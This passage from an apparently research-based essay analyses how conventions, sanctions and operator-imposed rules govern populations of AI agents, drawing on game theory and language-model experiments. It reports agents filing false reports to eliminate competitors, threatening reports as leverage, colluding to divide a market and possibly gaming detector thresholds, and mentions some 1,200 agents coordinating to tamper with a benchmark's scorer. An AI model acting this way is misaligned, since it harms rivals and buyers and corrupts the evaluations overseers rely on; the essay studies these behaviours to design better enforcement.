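The bans were not enough to persuade India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's population and small but growing consumption of the chemicals. Both made clear that they would join only with adequate financial help. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for 1991–93 and another $80 million for India and China if they joined. The OECD considers the fund critical to persuading them. Once they had joined, the shrinking market outside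 the treaty made joining worthwhile for almost every other country. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty.

The OECD warns that nobody can separate the effect of the bans from that of the fund, the ten-year grace period for developing countries and growing public concern. Brack (1996), in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, reports that some negotiators mainly wanted the bans to widen participation, while others mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett thinks this second aim made the threat of bans believable, because members that feared losing production to outsiders had their own reason to carry it out. He also credits an implicit threat to restrict trade with keeping Russia compliant when it was close to breaking the rules.

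The method may not work as well for other problems. Almost everything countries trade causes some greenhouse gas emissions, so a similar ban to protect the climate would have to cover almost all trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may be neither credible nor legitimate.

One simulation of climate negotiations gives a more encouraging result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RICE-N, a model of the climate and the world economy in which each region is a learning agent. Regions that accept a proposed rate of emission cuts form a club, and outsiders pay a tariff that rises with their shortfall. The club sustained itself in the configurations that researchers tried. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), pairs of agents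 can agree to cut methane, and an agent that cuts less than it promised pays a fixed penalty. The researchers also set the penalty to zero to test whether agents can learn to cooperate without it. In both simulations the program imposed the penalties, so the agents did not have to decide to impose them.

### An agent that nobody can sanction

Now suppose sanctions can't reach one of the ten agents. The other nine still join to avoid sanctions and get 1.7 each, while the tenth stays out and gets 2.7. Its contribution would be worth 0.3 to each of them, but they don't need it. Even if sanctions couldn't reach six agents, the remaining four would still get 0.2 each. But agents beyond reach do so much better that others may try to escape sanctions too.

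Next, suppose that this agent can also do damage. It dislikes the norm and will lower each of the nine agents' payoffs by *d* for as long as they keep it. Each of them gets 1.7 − *d* if they keep the norm and 0 if they drop it, so the norm is worth keeping over the agent's objection as long as *d* is below 1.7. Above 1.7, the agent has a veto in practice, although the pact gives it none, because the nine must buy its agreement, build a defence or give up the norm.

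The nine may want to offer the agent something in return for its agreement before they have to. The table uses Nash's bargaining solution and assumes that the nine bargain as one party, that the agent loses nothing by causing damage, that it can commit to its threat, and that a deal includes its contribution.

| Damage to each of the nine | Each of the nine, no deal | The agent, no deal | Each of the nine, deal | The agent, deal |
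|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.81 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.31 | 8.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.01 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0 (norm dropped) | 0 | 1.11 | 10 |

The agent does best with a threat that falls just short of destroying the norm. If the norm collapses, the agent loses the 2.7 it gained from the others' contributions, which weakens its position.

For the same reason, its threat is less believable than it looks. An agent that only wants a higher payoff has no reason to end a norm that gives it 2.7 for nothing, unless it has already bound itself to do so. The threat is serious if the agent would gain more than 2.7 by ending the norm, for instance because the norm stops it from selling something harmful.

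It also matters whether the damage depends on the norm. If the agent will do the same damage whether or not the nine contribute, they are still 1.7 better off with the norm than without it. They might pay the agent to stop, but that would be payment for protection, and the nine would not need its agreement to benefit from the norm.

### Language models that choose their own group

The examples so far assume that agents recognise when a sanction makes joining worthwhile. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would choose to live under sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally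 among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

The design follows an earlier experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues, whose results appear in the first row.

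| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |

Llama and GPT-4o nearly always chose the group in which others could punish them, but then hardly punished anyone. The reasoning models in the last three rows, which work through a problem step by step before answering, contributed less, and o1-mini mostly avoided sanctions and contributed little or nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself bring more cooperation. But their models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they ran o3-mini at high effort only once.

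That single run shows that punishment can destroy more than contributions add. With no contributions and no sanctions, each agent would have had 40 tokens a round. Contributions of 12.6 should have raised this to about 47.5, but the agents averaged 37. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must have destroyed the difference.

Because the agents chose their own groups, the study cannot show that sanctions made anyone contribute more. Models inclined to cooperate may have preferred the group with sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests the effect more directly by adding a punishment stage to a game in which agents do not choose a group. This stage raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the simulated agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size.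 *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that punishment reduced contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared. Contributions fell most among the models that punished most.

These results are a reason not to rely on language models to police one another. They are less relevant to a fixed penalty that is certain to apply to every outsider. The ten-agent example and the climate simulations both assume such a penalty.

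Agents can also discipline a group by leaving it. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), 30 language-model agents could place themselves under a "centre", another agent that made decisions for its members. Larger groups were more efficient and shared more of the fees, which drew agents in. A centre could also exploit its members, but centres that did so lost members to other groups. The threat of leaving restrained a centre only because its members had other groups to join.

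## Conventions that spread without agreement

A convention can bind agents that never learned a rule was forming, whereas an agent that stays out of a pact at least knows the pact exists. Suppose the agents of the twenty houses send one another demand forecasts in either of two formats. Nobody proposes a standard, agrees to one or has a chance to refuse one, but after some weeks all the agents use the same format because each copied its recent partners.

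Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, tested whether language models would produce such conventions. Their agents played the *naming game*:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each chooses a name, usually a single letter, from the same list, without seeing the other's choice.
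3. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. Otherwise, each loses 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both choices and the result. It holds only the last five games.

The program then picked another pair. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own points and was not told it belonged to a population. Agents received no reward for agreement beyond their pair.

In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. Their choices rarely matched at first, but then they settled on one letter. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a common letter by round 15, while the older Llama 2 took longer. If a round has as many games as there are agents, as in the group's later papers, each agent had played about 30 times by then. Llama 3 also reached consensus in a population of 200.

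Nobody's approval was needed because each agent gains by matching its partners. If an agent expects a share *b* of its partners to choose a certain letter, choosing that letter earns it 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) on average, so it does best to choose the letter it expects to be most common. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) found that this rule describes the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash well. Once everyone else uses M, an agent that uses Q gets −50 instead of 100, so the convention is binding even though no agent enforces it.

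Agreement between neighbours doesn't always spread to everyone. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had each of 16 agents play only with three fixed neighbours. More competing letters stayed in use when the network was more centralised or clustered, and agents with a longer memory settled into this divided state sooner.

### The name that wins

Flint Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with only two letters, Q and M. Agents of every model chose the two about equally often on their first move. Yet M became the convention in all 40 populations of Llama 3, all 40 of Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 of Llama 2 and 26 of 40 of Claude. Claude's result is weak evidence of a bias, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

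The bias came from how agents reacted to their first few games. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this add up because each agent's choice goes into another agent's memory.

Interaction can reverse agents' initial preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely each model was to choose a word for every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger populations. Some populations settled on the word their members had at first disfavoured. The winner became more predictable as the population grew, and above a certain size the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the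 model and the words. A vote before the first game could therefore have chosen a different word from the one the agents ended up using.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by filling every agent's memory with successful games using one letter. They then added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to switch the whole population to that other letter.

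| Model | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people found that a convention could be overturned once 25% of the group was committed to an alternative. This threshold varies widely among the models. Llama 2 gave up the convention M only when a majority of agents were committed to an alternative, while Llama 3.1 abandoned the convention Q without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough because Llama 3 had a shorter memory and only three runs per test, and the other models had to switch within 30 rounds.

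### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They argue that the simulation makes agents keep the last name on which they matched, so repeating it is a trivial result. They also suspect that the models learned about such games from research papers in their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked each about it ten times. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repetition as the best move after a success. Fewer predicted that the whole population would converge.

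In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that keeping a matched name is a standard part of the naming game and explains agreement only within a pair. Different pairs match on different names at first, so the population would stay divided if every agent kept its first successful name, as GPT-4.1 recommended when Barrie and Törnberg asked it. All the models the researchers questioned also assumed the game had only two players. An agent that knows the theory still can't use it to predict which of two equally good names will win.

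The reply is less convincing where it cites the committed minorities, because an agent that has learned from textbooks to match its partners would also switch once enough of them used another letter. Llama 3.1's unprompted move from Q to M is better evidence, because each agent remembered only successes with Q and the textbook advice was to keep choosing it. So training data may explain why the models try to match, but not which letter they settle on or how many agents it takes to replace it. Either way, the agents ended up bound by a letter that none of them had approved. The dispute matters more for predicting behaviour, since models may coordinate less well in situations they do not recognise.

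### When a dissenter conforms

The names in these experiments were all worth the same. Suppose instead that the houses' agents earn 100 each if both use format X, 40 each if both use format Y, and −50 each if their formats differ. Let *p* be the share of the other agents that use Y. An agent then expects

- 40*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 90*p* − 50 from using Y, and
- 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p* from using X.

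The two payoffs are equal when *p* = 150/240 = 0.625. If more than 62.5% of the others use Y, a dissenter does better by conforming, even though every agent would be better off if all used X. If all used Y, an agent that switched to X by itself would get −50 instead of 40.

More generally, let *a* be the payoff from matching on the established convention, *b* the payoff from matching on the alternative, and *c* the payoff from failing to match. If *c* is lower than both *a* and *b*, a dissenter conforms when the share of conforming agents exceeds

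*p*\* = (*b* − *c*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *c*)).

If the two conventions are equally good, *p*\* is one half, whatever the payoff from a mismatch. When the alternative is better than the established convention, as X is here, *p*\* rises with that payoff. For example, an agent with software that can partly convert between formats might get 30 from a mismatch instead of −50. It would then choose X until 87.5% of the others used Y. If it got more than 40 from a mismatch, it would never conform. An outside option therefore helps an agent resist a convention, much as it helps an agent refuse a bad contract.

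Agents that can talk can also escape a bad convention by agreeing to switch on the same day. Agents in the naming game can't do this, but deployed agents often can. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, mention about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 while working together to tamper with a benchmark's scorer.

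### Why a minority is often enough

A minority of 21% could convert a population of Claude agents even if each agent conforms to the majority. This is because an agent sees only its last five partners, who may not be representative of the population.

Suppose the two names are equally good, 25% of the agents are committed to the new one, and every other agent copies the majority of its last five partners. At least three of those five will be committed agents about 10% of the time. Agents that see this majority switch, which raises the share using the new name from 25% to about 33%. An agent now sees a majority for the new name 20% of the time, which raises the share to about 40%, and so on until everyone has switched. With 15% committed, the same process stalls when about 20% use the new name. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, about 17% must be committed for everyone to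 switch.

Unequal payoffs change this threshold greatly. With the payoffs above, an agent switches from format Y to X once two of its last five partners use X, but switches from X to Y only once four of them use Y.

| Established convention | Partners out of five that make an agent switch | Committed share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equally good names | 3 | 17% |
| Y, the worse format | 2 | 3% |
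| X, the better format | 4 | 40% |

A convention that is bad for everyone can therefore be easy to overturn, even though no agent has a reason to abandon it while the others keep it. Real models do not follow this rule exactly. Claude's threshold is 21%, close to the rule's 17%, but Llama 2's is 67%.

The rule also suggests that agents with longer memories should be harder to convert, because a long record is less likely to contain an accidental majority. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found that they were harder to convert in a simulation without language models. Each ordinary agent adopted whichever of two behaviours had been more common among its neighbours over the current step and a set number of past steps. Each extra step of memory raised the tipping threshold by less than the one before.

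Movement had the largest effect. When the committed agents stayed in place, they had to make up about 25% of the population for the new behaviour to spread to half of it. When they could occasionally trade places with a neighbour, only about a tenth as many were needed, because they reached new neighbourhoods. Given enough time, the new behaviour took over completely in most settings. A threshold measured over 30 rounds may therefore make a convention seem safer than it is in the long run.

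### Position in the network

Shymanski and colleagues found in their simulation that the shape of the network had little effect on the threshold, but they compared grids and "small-world" networks, in which most agents have a similar number of neighbours. Passaro and colleagues included networks with hubs, which are agents with many more links than the others. They simulated populations of 10,000 agents using the choice probabilities of four language models. On the most uneven network, the median committed share needed was 3% if the committed agents were hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest links.

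The three thresholds are similar after adjusting for how many links each agent has. The hubs in that network have about 55 links on average, the least connected half of the agents have between four and five, and the average for all agents is 8.6. If the agents use every link equally often, a hub plays over six times as many games as an average agent, and a poorly connected agent plays about half as many. Each threshold then corresponds to between 16% and 19% of the places in all games. The outcome seems to depend on how often other agents meet the new convention, rather than on how many agents hold it.

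A convention's strength also depends on its rival. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured how large a committed group must be to replace one convention with another, using agents based on four open-weight models and several sets of conventions, such as colours, shapes and words for emotions. In one population, a committed group of 3% could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A convention that resists a direct challenge may still give way in stages, if the population first moves to a third convention that is easier to replace. Such indirect routes were uncommon, and fewer than 10% of those with one intermediate step required less total committed effort than the direct change. But because they exist, testing a convention against a single rival can make it look harder to replace than it is. Flint and colleagues also point out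 that a well-chosen intermediate step could help a population leave a harmful convention.

### Norms that cost something to keep

A convention can survive even if it is burdensome to follow. Format Y might be worth 100 points to each agent but take 60 points' worth of computing to produce, which leaves the 40 in the example. When everyone else uses Y, an agent would keep using it as long as the computing took less than 150 points, the difference between a match and a mismatch.

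The evening rule on the power line is different because an agent that breaks it loses nothing by acting differently from the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between houses, drawing freely earns 0.5 more than holding back whatever the other agent does, so no share of conforming agents is large enough to make a dissenter conform. Even if nineteen houses habitually held back, the twentieth would gain by drawing freely, unless someone punished it or it expected the others to retaliate.

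So the naming game results apply to shared formats, protocols and vocabularies. They also apply to parts of more demanding norms, such as which of several acceptable rules for sharing the line the agents come to expect. They do not show that agents will keep a rule when each would prefer to break it while the others keep it.

### Norms that favour some agents

Suppose that matching on Y is worth 100 to large houses and 10 to small ones, and matching on X is worth 10 to large houses and 100 to small ones. A mismatch still gives either kind −50. By the formula, a small house conforms to Y once more than 71% of the others use it, and a large house does so once more than 29% do. If Y becomes established, a single small house gets 10 by conforming and −50 by refusing, so it will conform for as long as the others do, though it gets a tenth of what large houses get.

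Small houses can do better by refusing Y together. If they make up a share *s* of a large population and all use X, each gets 100*s* − 50(1 − *s*) = 150*s* − 50, which is more than 10 if *s* is above 40%. If half the houses are small, refusing together gets each of them 25, and the large houses fall from 100 to 25. Neither side then has a reason to switch, so both formats survive. The large houses would gain if the small ones returned to Y, and could offer to pay them to do so. If only a fifth of the houses are small, refusing together leaves each of them with −20, so they have no reason to do it.

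### What bargaining power amounts to

A population like this rarely needs any single agent's cooperation. If one of 24 agents refuses to use the common name, each of the others fails to match in one game out of 23, which lowers its average score by about 6.5 points per game. A hub's cooperation matters more, because an agent with four neighbours loses a quarter of its matches if one of them is a hub that refuses.

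Agents also have power through numbers, and one company, rather than a coalition of owners, may control them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies players who take advice from competing language models. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, models that advise more players do worse, but in a game that rewards the majority, they do better for their players. In an example of the majority game with ten players, a model that advises only one player cannot form a winning group. So a company whose model runs many of the agents may set conventions for the rest without making them an offer.

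The remaining source of power is stubbornness, which brings heavy losses to the stubborn agents. When five of 24 Claude agents are committed to a new letter, each matches only the other four and averages about −24 points per game while the rest keep using the old one. The other agents average about 67. If all 24 matched, each would get 100, so a committed agent loses about 124 points per game and each ordinary agent loses about 33. By the usual definition, a committed agent has no threat advantage, because it hurts itself more than it hurts any of the others. It prevails because only the others change their behavior in response to losses. An owner would program an agent this way only if the new convention were worth the temporary loss, or if others bore that loss.

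### Whether conforming is consent

By the baseline test, conforming may look like acquiescence. Before any convention existed, an agent choosing between two equally good names matched half the time and averaged 25 points. Once everyone else has settled on one name, an agent that refuses to use it gets −50. But the others use the name because matching each other earns them points, not to punish the refusal, and they would use it even if the dissenter did not exist.

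Conforming is not consent either, because nobody asked for the agent's approval. In the naming game, the agents could not have approved of a convention for the whole population, since their prompts did not tell them that there was a population. An agent that conforms has a reason to keep the norm, but it would have the same reason if the norm were unfair to it or worse for everyone.

It can become acquiescence if the others deliberately punish refusal. Suppose the large houses could read both formats but rejected every forecast in X until the small houses gave it up. The small houses would be giving in to a punishment, although an observer would see the same mismatches as before. Committed agents are harder to judge. They impose a loss of 33 points on each of the others, relative to the established convention, in order to change what the others do. But the others are still better off than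 before any convention, with 67 points instead of 25, and from that baseline the committed agents have only withdrawn part of a benefit they helped create.

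## Rules imposed by whoever runs the environment

Whoever runs the environment can impose a rule without asking the agents, whereas conventions grow out of what agents do and no single agent can decree one. The company behind a social network, or the operator of the power line, can write a rule into every agent's instructions and remove the agents that break it. But it still has to find out who broke the rule, and an operator with thousands of agents may need them to report violations.

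In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (ICML 2026), Ye and Steinhardt tested how well such rules work among language-model agents competing in three simulated environments.

| Environment | What an agent does each round | What it earns | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Posts an advertisement for its product | The votes it gets from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
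| Chatbots | Answers the same request as a rival | 1 if most of five simulated users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The number of fish it catches | A United Nations code for fisheries |

The agents' instructions include the rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims. In each of up to 15 rounds, an agent may report others for breaking a rule. The only sanction is removal, after which an agent earns nothing. The agents are never asked to accept the rules, and they cannot leave.

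Half the agents in each run are meant to be good and half bad. The researchers made bad agents in two ways. They trained some on examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to advertising or fishing, because earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. They prompted others with aggressive instructions. The mildest was to win at all costs, and the most explicit was to use reports to get rid of competitors.

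### Reports as a weapon

The simplest scheme removes every agent that anyone reports. In the social media and chatbot environments, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code used this scheme against their rivals, filing far more false reports than the good agents did, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because its product competed with theirs. The scheme removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

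The gain from a false report can be small, but agents lose nothing by reporting under this scheme. For example, if 16 agents share 64 votes, removing one raises the average for the rest from 4 to about 4.3.

In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports. Agents that overfish deplete the stock for everyone, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting them. Agents with the mildest aggressive prompt, however, reported so indiscriminately that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

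A few bad agents also threatened to report competitors as leverage. An operator's enforcement scheme can thus give some agents a new threat advantage. Suppose B expects to earn 40 in the remaining rounds, and A can have B removed without losing anything itself. Suppose also that A can commit to the threat, that B cannot report A in return, and that the two can transfer payoff. Under Nash's 1953 theory, B then transfers 20 to A in exchange for A's silence.

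### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt's first improvement is to check reports. A small language model, the verifier, reads the accused agent's recent actions, and the platform removes the agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This protects many good agents, but a false reporter can try again in the next round. A harsher version removes the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. Because honest agents and the verifier both sometimes make mistakes, this version also removes agents that were trying to help.

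The sturdier design keeps an estimate of how reliable each agent's reports are. Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has upheld and *f* the number it has rejected. In the simple version, the agent's reliability is

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

The constants treat a new agent as if it had already filed three reports, two of them valid, so it starts at 2/3. The scheme then works as follows:

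1. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reliability to the accused agent's suspicion score.
2. Once the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the accused agent.
3. If it finds a clear violation, the platform removes that agent.
4. The platform then updates the reliability of every agent that contributed to the score, and resets the score to zero.

A report from a new agent is enough to start an examination. After one false report, an agent's reliability falls to 1/2, and its next report needs support to start one.

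An agent can get around the simple version by mixing true reports with false ones, since two valid reports make up for each false one. In the final design, the first false report counts three times as much as a valid one, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

| False reports | Reliability with no valid reports, simple | Same, escalating | Valid reports needed to return to 2/3, simple | Same, escalating |
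|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Under the escalating version, an agent with three false reports and no valid ones would have to report the same rival seven times to trigger another examination on its own. To keep its reliability at 2/3 or higher, an agent that files 300 reports can file up to 100 false ones under the simple version, but only 9 under the escalating version. Ye and Steinhardt prove that, in general, the number of false reports an agent can file without falling below a given reliability grows in proportion to its total reports under the simple version, but only with the square root of that total under the escalating version. The proof does not cover verifier errors or agents that coordinate their reports.

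### Which agents the schemes removed

Ye and Steinhardt compared the schemes by how quickly each removed agents that had broken a rule relative to agents that had not. A score of 1 means a scheme did no better than removing agents at random. A scheme that removes violators at a steady three times the rate of compliant agents scores 3. The table covers the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code ("trained") and those with the most explicit prompt ("told").

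| Scheme | Social, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Social, told | Chatbots, told | Fishing, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Simple reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
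| Escalating reliability | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters works best against agents that were told to abuse reports, because they file so many that they soon get removed. But with trained agents in the chatbot environment, it removed compliant agents faster than violators. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 tested combinations of environment and bad agent, so it suits an operator that does not know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. It used 63% to 171% as much computing as checking every report, and used less in eight of the 12 cases.

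The scores are approximate because another model decided which agents had broken a rule, and it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that a more expensive model found. The scores also measure removal rather than deterrence. The agents saw a list of those removed, but not who had reported them or whether the verifier had upheld a report, so they had little information they could use to improve their behavior.

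The more serious limit for the question of consent is that nobody needed the agents that the platform removed. Removing a rival frees votes or fish for the others, but the battery house is needed on cold nights. Ye and Steinhardt mention milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or limits on how often an agent can act, but did not test them. Even suspending the battery house would have to wait for warm weather.

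### How far enforcement depends on the agents

The platform imposed its rules without anyone's approval, but all five schemes begin with a voluntary report. If no agent files one, the platform removes nobody. In early trials of the chatbot environment, good agents often failed to report even obvious violations. The researchers then added a line to every agent's instructions, telling it to consider whether its last opponent had committed a violation that the agent should report.

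The platform needs some agents to report violations, but no particular one, because one report from an agent in good standing is enough to start an examination. An agent that refuses to report can't prevent an examination as long as another that saw the violation is willing to report it. Agents that report can be selfish, as the accurate reports in the fishing environment show.

The platform could also detect violations without reports. The model that judged violations for the study examined the agents' behaviour in every round, whether or not anyone had reported them. With 64 agents and 15 rounds, that takes up to 960 judgments per run. Ye and Steinhardt study reports because they consider such monitoring hard to scale, so their platform relies on its agents' reports to save money. An operator with more money or cheaper models would rely on them less.

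An operator can also reward agents for enforcing rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues trained agents without language to gather berries, including a poisonous kind whose effects were delayed. The agents learned to avoid the poison better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it, which the simulation gave them an incentive to do. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because it gave the agents more practice in enforcement. They learned to comply only after others had learned to punish. Agents can therefore learn to enforce a rule without approving of it, even if the rule is pointless.

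Ye and Steinhardt suggest a similar incentive, a small reward for each report the verifier upholds. They also suggest requiring agents to review one another's behaviour to stay on the platform. Helping with enforcement would then be another imposed rule, and the platform would have to detect careless reviews.

### Enforcement without reports

Voluntary reports are least useful when all the agents breaking a rule gain from doing so and the harm falls on outsiders. Two firms that have divided a market, for example, have no reason to report each other. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *governance graph* for such cases, which is a public description of who may act, what the operator can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how the operator records evidence. The graph is meant to make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever its values.

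Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea on a simulated market based on earlier work by Lin and colleagues. Two firms make the same two goods. One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. In Lin and colleagues' version, the price of a good is 100 minus half the total amount the firms produce. The firms choose quantities and cannot talk to each other. The table compares the Nash equilibrium with a division of the market in which each firm makes only the good it makes more cheaply.

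| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Units of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

Each firm gains about 356 a round from the division, and the buyers pay for it. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty and *S* the expected loss from that penalty. By Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition, enforcement deters the division if

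*p* × *S* ≥ the gain from colluding.

If the operator catches the firms half the time, the penalty must therefore be worth at least 711.

In the experiment, one program checks public data on quantities and market shares for signs of collusion. Another applies penalties, but only those the graph lists. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort a suspension of several rounds. Good behaviour restores its standing. The operator publishes all this before the first round. No firm signs the published file, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a "public contract".

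The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each: this system, no rules, and a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing against copies of themselves and against each other.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44% | 3.02 |
| Governance graph | 6% | 1.82 |

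The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The governance graph reduced average collusion for every model and every pair. It did so without the firms' approval or reports, which shows that an operator with good public data needs neither.

But the firms did not simply comply. The operator imposed 427 fines over the 90 runs, and 81 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The scale measures how far the firms divide the market, so it can miss other forms of collusion. With the figures above, suppose each firm made 30 units of each good. The price would still be 70, each firm would earn 1,500 instead of the competitive 1,444, and the run would score 0. The detector also looks for firms whose outputs stay unusually similar, which might catch this. The authors warn that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

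Suspension, the harshest penalty, also has a drawback. With only two firms, suspending one leaves buyers with a single seller, which the rules are meant to prevent. The operator suspended a firm only 12 times.

### The case for asking first

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, argues that consent should be central to how agents govern themselves. He starts from the people an agent affects. An agent that posts a photograph of its user, Alice, with her friends acts for Alice but also affects her friends' privacy. Singh thinks that, ideally, anyone an action might harm should consent to it. He also thinks that inflexible constraints can't be effective in complex settings, so agents have to govern one another as they go.

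His standard for consent is stricter than the baseline test. Consent must be visible to others and free of coercion, and the person giving it must understand it, mean it, and have true and complete beliefs about what they are accepting. The party receiving it must not mislead them or hold them in subjection. By this standard, the owners in Anthropic's market did not fully consent to their deals, because they did not know that a weaker model was bargaining for them. An agreement between a weak agent and a much stronger one may also fail this standard, even if the stronger one made no threat.

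Applying this to every rule would bring back the universal veto. A firm that profits from collusion would never consent to a fine for it, and an agent that relies on deceptive advertising would refuse a ban on it. Such agents arguably have no right to be asked, because their conduct harms others who haven't consented to it. Singh's principle supports restraining them, since it protects the buyers as much as the firms. But someone must decide whose consent counts when the two sides disagree, and that decision can't rest on consent alone.

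### Entering as a way of consenting

Operators can argue that an agent consents to the rules by entering. Singh similarly holds that joining a system subjects an agent to its norms, so the agent must consent to the role it takes on there. The argument is good if the agent's owner read the rules and could have used another platform. The operator need not seek consent to each rule, just as a chess club need not ask new members to approve each rule of chess.

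The same argument arose much earlier about governments. John Locke held that people are subject to a government only by their consent, but that merely living in a country counts as tacit consent. As Singh recounts, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent empty, because those who consent and those who don't end up under the same laws. She thought a government's legitimacy depends instead on its moral character.

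Whether an agent can work on another platform affects how harsh the rules can become. Suppose an advertising agent earns 10 a week on one platform and could earn 4 on a rival. The first platform's operator introduces a rule that lowers the agent's earnings.

| Cost of the new rule | Agent's earnings if it stays | What it does with a rival platform | What it does without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Stays | Stays |
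| 5 | 5 | Stays | Stays |
| 8 | 2 | Leaves | Stays |

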